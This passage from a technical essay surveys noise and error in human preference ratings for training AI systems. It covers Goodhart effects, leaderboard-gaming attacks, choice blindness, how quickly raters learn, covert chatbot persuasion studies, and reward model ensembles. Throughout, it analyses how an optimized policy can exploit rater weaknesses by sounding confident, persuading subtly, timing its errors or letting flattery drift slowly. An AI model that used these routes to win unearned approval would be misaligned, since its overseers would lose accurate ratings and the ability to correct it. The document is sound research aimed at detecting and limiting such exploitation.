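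Collecting more ratings removes only the errors in the first row, where raters agree least. When most raters get a pair wrong, item-dependent error becomes shared error, and more ratings of that pair only make the wrong answer look more certain. High agreement between raters is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

Published agreement rates are modest. Pairs of raters or researchers in the summarization project and AlpacaFarm agreed on about 66 to 77% of comparisons. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of human preferences between AI answers, researchers and annotators agreed about 63% of the time. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) found that 50 new participants agreed with the HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time.

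If two people each err independently with probability e on every pair, they agree (1 − e)² + e² of the time. Agreement of 63% then implies that each is wrong on about a quarter of pairs. But estimates of the noise in this dataset vary widely. Wu puts it at 10 to 15%, while Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, cite work that found more than 25%.

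The highest estimate comes from Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. They used software that flags labels likely to be wrong, and it flagged 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, 48% in SHP and under 4% in HelpSteer, all of which are sets of human preferences. Nobody checked the flagged labels against a known truth, so some may be reasonable minority opinions.

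### How independent noise slows improvement

Let X be an output's true quality and Z an error that is independent of it, so that the rating is r = X + Z. If both follow normal distributions, the expected quality of an output rated r is

E[X | r] = E[X] + (r − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z))

The fraction is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from quality, so it is one half when quality and error vary equally. The next table applies this to the case where a developer keeps the highest-rated of n outputs, assuming quality and error each have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.

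| Samples n | Winner's average rating | Winner's true quality | True quality if ratings were exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 60,000 | 6.04 | 3.02 | 4.27 |

With this much noise, the developer needs about 100 samples to get the quality that 16 would give with exact ratings. This kind of noise slows improvement but never reverses it, no matter how many samples the developer chooses from.

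Rating the winning outputs again shows how much of their high scores was luck. If new raters judged the winner among 1,000 outputs, they would give it 2.29 on average instead of 4.58, because they would not repeat the lucky errors that helped it win. They would still repeat any errors they share with the original raters, so a second rating can't show whether the rest of the score reflects quality.

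### When rare, large errors dominate

Noise can undo the gains from selection if extreme errors are common enough. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied heavy-tailed errors, whose chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential in x. They proved that if these errors are independent of quality, and extreme quality is sufficiently rarer than extreme error, the outputs with the very highest ratings are no better on average than ordinary ones. The result requires a slightly stronger condition than a heavy tail, but most familiar heavy-tailed distributions meet it. If errors have very light tails and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit as the required rating rises.

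The difference is large even when the errors have the same variance. Below, quality is normally distributed with variance 1, and the errors have variance 3. The heavy-tailed errors follow Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom.

| Rating | Expected quality, normal error | Expected quality, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.83 |
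| 10 | 2.50 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 5.00 | 0.20 |

Heavy-tailed error is less harmful at low ratings because most of the errors are small. But a rating of 20 is far more likely to come from a single very large error than from exceptional quality, so the output is probably ordinary.

A penalty on KL divergence does not prevent this failure. Suppose the chance of a score above 1,000 is one in a billion under the starting policy. A policy that produces such scores once in a thousand outputs raises its average score by about 1 point, while its KL divergence from the starting policy is only about 0.013 nats. If the scores have a heavier tail and the policy produces the extreme ones more rarely, the divergence can be arbitrarily close to zero.

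Direct human ratings have some protection because most scales are bounded. On a scale from 1 to 5, no error can exceed 4 points, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents this kind of collapse. But the bound is a drawback when the real stakes are unbounded. In their example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards has no incentive to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

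A reward model fitted to bounded ratings can still give unbounded scores. Kwa and colleagues tested two public reward models for heavy-tailed scores, using up to 30,000 sampled texts at a time. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also used a gradient-based attack to search for high-scoring text, but found only small gains from very improbable text. A policy that used the best result 1% of the time would incur 13 nats of KL divergence and raise its average score by less than 0.03.

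This makes the decline in the 2022 scaling experiments harder to explain. If a reward model's errors were light-tailed and independent of quality, optimizing its score should not have made the outputs worse. Kwa and colleagues think the errors were not independent of quality, and that whatever pushed the score up also made the outputs worse. They allow that heavy tails might still turn up in stronger searches or in tests on OpenAI's own reward models.

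Errors that average to zero at every level of quality can also be harmful if their size depends on the item. Suppose raters judge very good and very bad outputs exactly, but add normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 to outputs within one standard deviation of average quality. Outputs rated 1.75 then have an expected quality of about 0.9, while those rated 4 have an expected quality of only 0.3. Exceptional outputs are so rare that a rating of 4 usually means a middling output with a lucky error. At very high ratings, expected quality approaches 1, the top of the middling range, rather than zero, the limit given by Kwa and colleagues, who devised the example. Independent noise would allow expected quality to rise without limit.

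### The case that noise protects raters

Suppose a trick raises the share of raters who choose an answer from 50% to 60%. An experimenter needs about 190 comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. If a quarter of the labels flip at random, the share rises only to 55%, and the experimenter needs about 780. In general, random flips at rate ε multiply the effect by 1 − 2ε and the number of comparisons needed by about 1/(1 − 2ε)².

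An optimizer can act on evidence that falls short of statistical significance, so these numbers are only a rough guide. But noise makes genuine improvements harder to detect by the same factor as tricks. Noise protects raters mainly when their weaknesses are small compared with the real differences between outputs, because the optimizer then finds the real differences first.

Research on reusing test sets provides a more formal argument. If researchers keep adjusting a model in response to its score on a held-out test set, they end up fitting the quirks of that sample. In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) studied an analyst who chooses each question in light of earlier answers. If each answer is an exact average over n test examples, the answers can become misleading after roughly n questions. Adding independent noise to each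 answer raises the limit to roughly n², ignoring constants and logarithms.

A follow-up paper, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015), describes a practical method called Thresholdout. The analyst submits a model, and the algorithm compares the model's average score on the training data with its score on the test set.

1. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that, and keeps the training score as the estimate.
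2. If they differ by more than a slightly randomized threshold, the analyst receives the test score with fresh noise added.
3. Each answer of the second kind uses up part of a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering.

To show the danger of reusing a test set, the researchers generated random labels that no model could predict with more than 50% accuracy. An analyst chose 500 of 10,000 meaningless features by checking which ones correlated with the labels in both the training and test sets. The resulting model appeared to be over 63% accurate on the test set. With Thresholdout, the analyst no longer overfitted to the test set.

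*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a leaderboard for machine-learning competitions that achieves this without adding noise. It releases a new, rounded score only if an entry clearly beats the competitor's previous best. Blum and Hardt tested it with an attack that needs no knowledge of the task. A competitor submits many random sets of answers, keeps those that score above average and combines them by majority vote. On an ordinary leaderboard with 4,000 hidden labels, about 500 random submissions should make guesswork look roughly 58% accurate.

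On an ordinary leaderboard, the possible error grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so 100 times as many submissions can make it ten times larger. On the Ladder, it grows only with a power of the logarithm of that number. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) describes a randomized version whose error bound shrinks faster as the test set grows. A test set 100 times larger reduces this bound about sixfold, compared with less than fivefold for the original Ladder. Withholding information is therefore the main defense, and adding noise is one way to do it.

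### Whether pooled human ratings meet the conditions

The guarantees for noisy answers require that:

- the examples are independent draws from the population of interest;
- the analyst sees the test set only through the protected answers;
- each answer includes new noise, of an amount chosen to suit the size of the set;
- the analyst stops when the budget for overfitting runs out.

A developer who collects new ratings for every output meets some of these conditions, because each rating contains new noise and cost limits the number of ratings. But nobody chooses the amount of noise, and it may depend on the output being rated.

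Fitting a reward model to pooled ratings removes most of the protection that noisy human ratings give against overfitting. Raters make errors only when they label the data, and the reward model learns some of those errors. An optimizer can then query the model's fixed scores without encountering new noise or running out of human ratings. The noise in the original labels does not hide the reward model's weaknesses from the optimizer and may create some of them.

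In AlpacaFarm, overoptimization appeared with variable labels but not with GPT-4's consistent ones. Dubois and colleagues measured variability as how often one annotation disagreed with the majority of three others. It was 0.10 for GPT-4 with a single prompt, 0.35 for people and 0.43 for the noisy simulated annotators. Overoptimization was strongest when the simulation combined varied annotators with randomly flipped labels, but it also seemed to occur with flipped labels alone. The researchers suspect that variable labels produce a worse reward model.

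They also had people compare the resulting policies with an older OpenAI model, Davinci003:

| Labels used in PPO training | Outputs people preferred to Davinci003's |
|---|---|
| Human | 55% |
| GPT-4, consistent | 50% |
| None (the starting policy) | 44% |
| Simulated, with random flips | 43% |

Training on the noisy simulated labels did not improve the policy, so their noise did not make optimization safer. The two sets of simulated labels came from different prompts, so noise may not explain the whole difference in results. The human labels were nearly as variable as the noisy simulated ones but produced the best policy, perhaps because they better reflected what the human judges wanted.

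Large datasets can average much of the noise away. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model's average accuracy on a standard benchmark fell from 84.3% to 80.4% when a quarter of the training labels were random, and to 75.7% when half were. With a quarter of the labels random, accuracy fell by about 1 point on ordinary chat but by 8 points on reasoning.

Im and Li proved a related result for a simplified model in which preferred and rejected answers form two clusters. If the clusters are far enough apart and there are enough labels, the error on new comparisons stays near zero even when almost half the training labels are wrong. If the clusters overlap more, learning takes far more data. Aouad and colleagues likewise expect that, when the labels are noisy, it takes more comparisons for their scaling law to show clearly.

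Averaging over many ratings reduces independent noise for the optimizer as well as the developer, so errors that raters share stand out more clearly. Even if a quarter of labels were flipped at random, about 20,000 comparisons would be enough to detect a feature that, before the flips, raised an answer's chance of being chosen from 50% to 52%. A dataset of 100,000 comparisons would contain that many if the two answers differed in that feature a fifth of the time. Noise therefore protects least against the rater weaknesses that training can exploit most widely.

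Even a perfect guarantee against overfitting would not correct errors that raters share, because it only ensures that the average score in a sample is close to the average in the population of raters the sample came from.

### How much data it takes to notice exploitation

A developer looking for exploitation has to find a change in the raters' errors despite the noise. Suppose the false positive rate rises from 40% to 45% after training. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% level, the number of judgments needed in each group is

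n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [0.40 · 0.60 + 0.45 · 0.55] / 0.05² ≈ 1,530

One group of judgments covers the old policy's outputs, and the other covers the new policy's. The calculation counts only wrong outputs, because false positives cannot occur on correct ones. If half of each policy's outputs are wrong and the developer does not sort them in advance, raters have to judge about 3,060 outputs from each policy. At three minutes per output, judging both sets takes about 300 hours. The developer also needs to know which outputs are wrong.

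Wen and colleagues could detect exploitation with far fewer judgments because the effects were large. Detecting a rise from 29.6% to 47.9%, as in their programming task, takes about 107 judgments per group. A study of that size would usually miss a 5-point rise, so finding no significant change would be weak evidence of safety.

Random slips further increase the number of judgments needed. If raters reverse one verdict in ten, a true rise from 40% to 45% appears as a rise from 42% to 46%, which takes about 2,400 judgments per group to detect. Several verdicts from one person also provide less information than the same number from different people. With 50 verdicts per rater and a correlation of 0.05 between them, the original 1,530 judgments become about 5,300.

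Noise slows both learning and auditing, but the optimizer usually has far more data. The developer can train a reward model on every comparison it collects, but can audit only with outputs whose quality it has established independently. These outputs are scarcest for the difficult tasks where raters are easiest to mislead.

### Choice blindness in preference labeling

People may also fail to notice when their recorded judgment is wrong. Psychologists call it "choice blindness" when someone secretly swaps a person's choice and the person does not notice. Wu tested this with 50 people recruited online, who each chose the better AI answer in 20 pairs. Four times per person, Wu presented the rejected answer on the next page as the participant's choice and asked for a reason. Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps.

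Their original choices were not necessarily arbitrary. In about 35% of the swapped cases, the written reason matched the answer the person had originally chosen, which suggests that they retained some memory of it. The reason matched the substituted answer in 21% of cases and was too vague to match to either in 36%. Language models did most of this sorting, with some manual checking. The page also showed only one answer, whereas professional rating tools often keep both visible.

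In a separate experiment, Wu reversed a random share of the labels in HH-RLHF and trained two kinds of reward model on the resulting data, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. The average score difference between preferred and rejected answers halved in the smaller model when 16.3% of labels were wrong, and in the larger when 32.6% were. Accuracy in picking the preferred answer changed much less, falling for the smaller model by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30%.

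An example shows why the two measures differ. If 90% of people prefer one answer, an accurate reward model scores it 2.2 higher, the logarithm of the odds. Reversing a fifth of the labels at random lowers the observed share to 74% and the score difference to about 1.05, but the same answer still scores higher. Losing more than half the difference may do less damage than it suggests, because shrinking every score by the same factor would not change which answer best-of-n selects, and in reinforcement learning it would act like weaker optimization pressure.

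But the ranking also changed. With 30% of labels reversed, the smaller model ordered about 20% of test pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels. Wu then used the reward models to choose among up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the chosen answers with a reward model trained on the original labels. These scores improved less as more labels were reversed, and not at all when half were. Yet the scores that each corrupted model gave its own choices rose with the number of candidates. This happens with any score, even a random one, because the highest of 64 numbers tends to exceed the highest of 8.

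A model trained with half its labels reversed learns nothing about people's preferences, but its scores still had a rank correlation of 0.39 with answer length. An optimizer using that model would tend to produce longer answers, even though the labels gave it no reason to. Noise can therefore let a bias from the network or its training replace the raters' judgment. How much the noise changed the model's reliance on length is uncertain, because the 0.16 that Wu gives for the uncorrupted model is an ordinary correlation, not a rank correlation. The fully corrupted model's ordinary correlation was 0.15.

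Errors did the most damage when they were concentrated on pairs with similar scores. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest score differences, the smaller model ordered 40% of test pairs differently, almost as many as when half of all labels were reversed at random. Reversing the 30% with the largest differences changed the order of only 23%. But Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, so the reversals were more like an error that all raters share on difficult pairs than like random mistakes.

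Together, the two experiments show that raters' own corrections and a reward model's accuracy are unreliable signs of bad labels. Wu could detect even 10% corruption by comparing several reward models with others trained on the original labels, but a developer whose labels were noisy from the start has no clean set for comparison. The results do not show that a policy can exploit choice blindness, or that real labels contain errors at the rates Wu tested. The experimenter made the swaps in both experiments, and no optimizer learned to cause them. The swaps shown to participants came after they had chosen, so those swaps did not corrupt any training labels.

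## Whether evaluators' learning and suspicion keep pace with the policy

Unlike a frozen reward model, human raters can learn from experience, but only from mistakes they discover. A rater who never notices a mistaken label has no reason to judge more carefully next time. How well learning protects raters depends on how fast the policy develops new ways to fool them and how fast they learn to recognize the old ones.

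### A two-rate model

Suppose a policy needs S human ratings to find an exploit, meaning a feature that earns approval the output doesn't deserve. After that, every output uses it. Each of these outputs has a probability q of showing the evaluators that it fooled them, for example because the code crashes or a researcher supplies the right answer. After L such revelations the evaluators discount the feature, and the policy starts searching for another. On average an exploit lasts for L/q ratings, so the long-run share of ratings that the policy exploits is

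(L/q) / (S + L/q)

| Ratings to find an exploit, S | Revelations needed, L | Chance of revelation, q | Ratings an exploit lasts | Share of ratings exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 5 | 1/2 | 10 | 0.5% |
| 2,000 | 5 | 1/1,000 | 5,000 | 71% |
| 2,000 | 1 | 1/1,000 | 1,000 | 33% |
| 2,000 | 5 | 1/10 | 50 | 2.4% |
| 20 | 5 | 1/2 | 10 | 33% |

Evaluators keep pace with the policy in the first row but not in the second. The policy searches equally slowly in both rows and evaluators need equally few lessons, so the only difference is how often they find out that they were wrong. Even evaluators who learn from a single revelation lose a third of the ratings when revelations are as rare as in the second row (third row). Slower learners lose very little if they find out one time in ten (fourth row). If q is zero, the exploit lasts forever, and retraining the reward model on new labels only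 passes on the same error.

The last row shows the effect of a surrogate, a model of the evaluators that the policy searches against. With a surrogate, the policy needs few human ratings to find a trick that works, so evaluators can lose a third of the time even when they catch half of its tricks.

The model holds S and L constant, which may be wrong in either direction. Exploits could become harder to find once people have learned the easy ones, and one lesson might cover a whole family of tricks. Experiments in which researchers retrained machines against their attackers provide some evidence on both possibilities.

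### Retraining a target against its attacker

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained simulated humanoid robots to beat opponents whose policies were frozen. In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker to a finish line. The blocker they trained never stood up but lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the sight of it made the runner fall over. It won 86% of matches, while an ordinary blocker won less than half.

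The researchers then retrained the runner against this opponent, whose win rate dropped to around 10%. But when they trained another blocker against the improved runner, it won at least as often as the first one had. The new blocker lay flat and tripped the runner, whereas the first had never touched it. A runner retrained only against the first blocker also lost its ability to play against an ordinary one, and a runner retrained against both lost to the ordinary one 57% of the time, up from 48%. Gleave and colleagues still saw some progress, since the second blocker had to physically obstruct the runner and could not win just by confusing it.

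Go programs have had more chances to adapt. After KataGo lost to the trick with a closed loop of stones, its developer added positions from that attack to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found that the old attacker then lost every game. After further training, the attacker won 92% of games, using 8% as much computation as the defense. The researchers then ran nine rounds in which the attacker and the program took turns improving. The final program usually beat the attackers from earlier rounds, but a newly trained attacker won 81% of games against it after using less than 5% as much computation as the program's own training. A Go program built on a different type of network also lost to the same kind of attack.

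In the model's terms, nine rounds did little to raise S. When the program looked only a moderate distance ahead, the new attacker became effective sooner than the original attacker had against the undefended KataGo, but attacking the program became harder when it looked further ahead.

People should need far fewer examples than the program did to learn to handle a family of tricks. Most of the attacks that worked reliably were variants of the same loop trick, with the stones arranged a little differently. The program had to learn these variants almost one at a time, whereas human players find them about equally easy to handle and can explain the danger to a novice in a few words.

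The Go programs also had a large advantage over human raters. They saw the result of every game, so their q was 1, and they still lost to new attackers. People learn more than the programs do from each mistake they discover, but raters may discover hardly any of theirs.

### What people learn with and without answers

Recognizing AI-written text is a convenient test of whether evaluators learn, because researchers know the right answer and most people start out bad at it. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages, one by a person and one by GPT-4o. About half the participants learned after each pair whether they had been right. They chose correctly 65.1% of the time, against 55.4% for those who got their results only at the end. The odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each trial for participants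 who got immediate feedback, while the others did not improve over the session.

Practice without feedback can apparently leave people certain and wrong, which is especially bad in a rater. The two groups were about equally confident, but among people without feedback, those who were most certain did worse than chance. A few were wrong almost every time, probably because they consistently applied a mistaken rule. Nobody in the feedback group stayed both certain and wrong.

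Some people seem to learn to recognize AI writing without formal feedback. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid annotators to sort articles into human and AI-written. Four who rarely or never used language models for writing flagged 57% of the AI articles but also 52% of the human ones. Five who used them often for writing flagged 93% of the AI articles and 4% of the human ones. By majority vote, these five misjudged only 1 of 300 articles. The researchers never told them which answers were right, but they had probably learned from their ordinary work, where they knew which drafts came from a chatbot.

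This skill did not always carry over to a new model. One of the five annotators had caught between 87% and 100% of the articles from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That person caught only 17% of those from OpenAI's o1-pro, a reasoning model that came out during the study, and none after the researchers instructed o1-pro to write more like a human. This annotator had relied too much on informality as a sign of a human author. The other four still caught nearly all the articles, though one of them began to wrongly flag 23% of the human-written ones. All these models date from 2024, and nobody had optimized them against these readers.

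Knowing that a machine wrote something does not tell a rater whether it is true. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) offers a closer parallel to judging truth. People earned money for correct answers in a ten-question quiz while a chat partner argued for either the right or the wrong answer to each question. When the partner argued for the wrong answer, quiz takers chose it 45.7% of the time if the partner was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 35.4% if it was a person who was also paid for success. Claude's influence declined during the quiz, but the human persuaders' influence did not. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to people discovering that the AI was unreliable.

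*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that people can match their reliance on a model to its accuracy within a few rounds if they learn the correct answers. It also explains that they often won't learn them, because people mostly ask about things they don't already know. The results of financial, dietary or career advice arrive late, and some historical and political disputes never get settled. For questions like these, q is close to zero.

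### Phishing training in large organizations

For years, many employers have tried to teach staff to spot deception by sending them imitation scam emails. Anyone who clicks the link sees a training page, and so learns of the mistake immediately. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues report a trial with more than 19,500 employees of a Californian health system. Some were randomly assigned one of four kinds of training page, and the rest an error page that did not reveal the test. Over eight months, employees in the training groups clicked only 1.7 percentage points less often on average than the others. By the end, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once.

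Most employees got few lessons because only about a tenth clicked in a typical month. More than half of visits to a training page lasted under ten seconds. People who completed an interactive version were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

Which of the ten phishing emails people received mattered much more than whether they had been trained. The weakest fooled 1.8% of recipients, and the strongest, about a change in vacation policy, fooled 30.8%. Training cut clicks on a fake account alert from 3.4% to about 1%, but it didn't help with the vacation email, which fooled 30 to 32% of the trained groups and 31% of the others. A scammer who tried all ten emails and kept the most effective one would therefore fool trained people about as often as untrained people. An optimizer selects in the same way, so evaluators' average improvement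 across many tricks is a poor guide to how well they will resist the one it ends up using.

Training can also backfire. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), a 15-month study of more than 14,000 employees, found that training pages did not make people more resistant and could make them more susceptible. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examined 17 phishing campaigns at a university with 19,341 employees. Of those who clicked on one email, 20% clicked on the next, compared with 9% of those who had not. Most of this gap came from lasting differences between people, but clicking and then seeing the training page also seemed to raise the chance of another click by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points, and by more when the next email used similar cues. Hydari and colleagues suggest that a mistake without consequences can embolden people.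 Training pages that made an emotional appeal or explained how to report an email largely removed the effect.

People need to find out that they were wrong, but that may not be enough. The Czech readers were concentrating on the task and got an answer after every pair, whereas an office worker gets perhaps one lesson in several months, in the middle of doing something else. A developer could give paid raters the kind of practice the Czech readers had wherever it has outputs of known quality, but users are more like the office workers.

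### Warnings and labels

Lain and colleagues had better results with warnings on the emails themselves, which people see before they make the mistake. Warnings also help against persuasive chatbots if they give the right information.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* describes an experiment in which 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy and moved their opinions by 12.6 points out of 100. Adding a prominent label stating that the content was AI-generated made no difference (the shift was 13.1 points). When people also saw the chatbot's instructions, including its goal of persuading them and an order to conceal that goal, the shift fell to 6.3 points. The label probably failed because at least 98% of people in every group, with or without the label, knew they had been talking to an AI. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their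 Persuasive Effects* (2025), almost 95% of participants believed the labels on written messages, but the labels changed neither how far the messages moved them nor how accurate they thought the messages were.

A warning about AI persuasion can work without being specific. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told people that developers or users can instruct language models to persuade, and that the models may present evidence selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings cut opinion change by 48%. Also telling people which side the chatbot would argue brought no significant further benefit.

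Shoppers may be harder to protect. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), some people received a warning that the chatbot would promote certain products, and those products carried a "Sponsored" label. The researchers suspect that shoppers noticed the label but didn't connect it to the chatbot's arguments.

The three experiments with political chatbots each measured a single conversation, and the effect of a warning may fade as people get used to it. In the longest test of repeated exposure, people had no warning beyond what they knew from joining a study. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 Americans a general-purpose chatbot in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. With some of them, the chatbot quietly argued against their view of a universal basic income whenever a conversation offered an opening. After eight weeks,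 their opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation (0.36), and the weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the effect.

Brief and rare mentions of the subject could explain most of this apparent resistance. The chatbot raised it in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of people never encountered it. People did become slightly suspicious. They were more likely than others to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 standard deviations) and less willing to keep using it (by 0.11).

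Raters already know that they are judging AI outputs, so they would learn nothing from an AI label. The closest equivalent to the warnings that worked would be telling raters that training has rewarded the policy for winning their approval. These experiments measured opinions, so they don't show whether this warning would make ratings more accurate.

### Suspicion as a threshold

Suppose an evaluator rates how convincing each output is and accepts those rated above a threshold. Ratings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean is 0 for wrong outputs and 1.5 for correct ones. A trusting evaluator uses a threshold of 0.5, and a suspicious one uses 1.25.

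Suppose 800 of 1,000 outputs are correct. The trusting evaluator accepts 62 of the 200 wrong outputs and the suspicious one accepts only 21, so the false positive rate drops from 31% to 11%. But the suspicious evaluator also rejects 321 correct outputs instead of 127, so total errors rise from 189 to 342. This kind of suspicion reduces false positives by adding false negatives, without improving anyone's ability to tell correct outputs from wrong ones.

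It also changes what the policy gains by changing its outputs. The table shows the gain in acceptance rate, in percentage points, when a persuasive feature, such as a confident tone, raises the impression by 1 point whether or not the output is correct.

| Change to the output | Trusting evaluator | Suspicious evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Making a wrong output correct | 53 | 49 |
| Adding the feature to a wrong output | 38 | 30 |
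| Adding the feature to a correct output | 14 | 30 |
| Adding the feature to every output | 19 | 30 |

Once the evaluator is suspicious, sounding confident increases the reward for wrong outputs by less than before. It increases the reward for correct outputs by more than twice as much as before, because many of them now fall just short of the threshold. Since most outputs are correct, the average reward for sounding confident rises, while the reward for being correct falls slightly. Training against suspicious evaluators could therefore produce a policy that sounds more confident on all outputs, including wrong ones.

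Much human feedback consists of comparisons, where a uniform threshold has no effect. A rater who must choose between two answers and distrusts both equally makes the same choice as one who trusts both. Suspicion changes the training data only if the rater distrusts features that one answer has and the other lacks.

Evaluators with that sort of suspicion favor replies that arouse less of it. Velez and colleagues took the opening messages of conversations in which their chatbot had argued covertly and also generated replies to them under openly persuasive instructions. A public reward model, which they used as a proxy for users' preferences, scored the covert replies 0.41 standard deviations higher than the open ones. People also found the open persuader much more obviously persuasive. A policy trained on such preferences would learn to be subtle. In this case, subtlety made the chatbot a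 far weaker persuader, so suspicion still limited the damage.

The quiz in Liu and colleagues' experiment allows a rough check on real people. Participants followed correct advice 88.6% of the time when it came from Claude and 85.1% when it came from human persuaders. Fitting the threshold model to these figures and those for wrong advice gives a separation between right and wrong advice of about 1.3 for Claude and 1.4 for humans, with a threshold about a quarter of a point lower for Claude. Most of Claude's advantage seems to come from people being more willing to accept whatever it argued for, right or wrong. We can't tell from the averages whether people trusted Claude more or Claude made every argument sound better, because the two are mathematically equivalent in this model.

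Evaluators need to get better at telling good answers from bad ones, which Orchinik and Rand call being more discerning instead of more skeptical. Their warning left trust in generative AI almost unchanged, which is encouraging. But the chatbots in their experiments always tried to persuade, on issues with reasonable arguments on both sides. The experiments didn't test whether people who had read the warning would also reject accurate advice.

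In the robot experiments, Gleave and colleagues tested an extreme form of suspicion by making a runner that could not see its opponent's position. It beat the adversarial blocker 99% of the time but lost to the ordinary one in 78% of games, compared with 47% for a runner that could see. Ignoring everything the other side controls prevents manipulation but also discards useful information.

### When people adapt in the wrong direction

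Experience can also make evaluators less careful. In the threshold example, a rater who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should set the threshold according to how common errors are. If half the outputs are wrong, the best threshold is 0.75, which lets through 23% of the wrong ones. If 20% are wrong, the best threshold lets through 57% of them, and if only 5% are wrong, 89%. By this standard, it is sensible for a rater to relax as the policy improves, and far fewer wrong answers reach them anyway. But almost all of the remaining wrong answers will pass, and the rater will rarely catch one.

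An attacker could exploit this by timing its errors. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Human Factors Reshape Adversarial Analysis in Human-AI Decision-Making Systems*, argue that people stop relying on a system that makes obvious errors, which limits the damage, but check it less carefully after a run of accurate answers. In their simulations, a few well-timed errors could do more harm than frequent ones. They simulated the people too, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

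Real users show signs of becoming less suspicious. During the first four weeks of Velez and colleagues' study, before the covert persuasion began, average trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale, a larger rise than in trust in AI generally. Some of that trust may have been deserved. After eight weeks of covert persuasion, participants trusted the chatbot about as much as people whose chatbot had no such instructions, so a developer who tracked only trust would have missed the persuasion. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) cites research on writing and analysis in which people relied on AI more and made less effort as they kept using it. Its title also indicates that a chatbot can correct people's false beliefs without teaching them to judge the next claim by themselves.

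Evaluators' standards can also drift. Suppose a user objects when an answer is more than 1 point more flattering than they expect, and their expectation moves a fifth of the way toward each new version of the chatbot. If flattery rises by s points per version, the gap between the chatbot and the user's expectation levels off at s/0.2, or 5s. With s = 0.3, the gap would level off at 1.5, but it passes 1 at the fifth version and the user objects. With s = 0.1, the gap never exceeds 0.5, so the user never objects, even though the chatbot is 3 points more flattering after thirty versions. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update of GPT-4o within days, but the same change spread over thirty updates might have drawn few complaints.

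Comparisons make slow drift harder to see because they have no fixed standard. If both answers come from the latest policy and both flatter, a rater can penalize one only for flattering more than the other. Once raters come to like the policy's usual style, they reward it for producing more of that style. Approval then rises even if the outputs stay the same, and a reward model trained on the new ratings learns to score answers by the raters' acquired taste.

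None of these experiments tracked the standards of paid raters over months of work on one policy. Meta's reward models for its chatbot characters became much less accurate within a month or two, which suggests that something changes, but either new kinds of output or new tastes could be the cause. A developer could separate the two by mixing a fixed set of old outputs into each batch and checking whether the ratings of those outputs change. For factual answers, a change would show that the raters had become more or less strict, since the right answers stay the same. For tone or style, the developer would still have to decide whether to train on the raters' old standard or their new one.

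## Whether a varied or rotating pool of raters prevents exploitation

A rater may repeatedly make a mistake that a colleague with different habits would catch. A developer could therefore have many different people judge the policy's outputs, or replace the raters regularly, so that no trick works on enough of them to be worth learning. How much this helps depends on how much the raters' errors overlap.

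### Ensembles of reward models

Most tests of this idea have used machines. An ensemble is a group of models that all score the same output, so that an optimizer has to raise their combined score. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the 2022 scaling experiments with five reward models, which they trained on the same labels from different random starting points. They compared three ways of combining the five scores:

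- **Mean:** the average score.
- **Worst case:** the lowest score.
- **Uncertainty-weighted:** the average minus λ times the variance of the scores, so that disagreement lowers the reward. The constant λ sets the size of the penalty.

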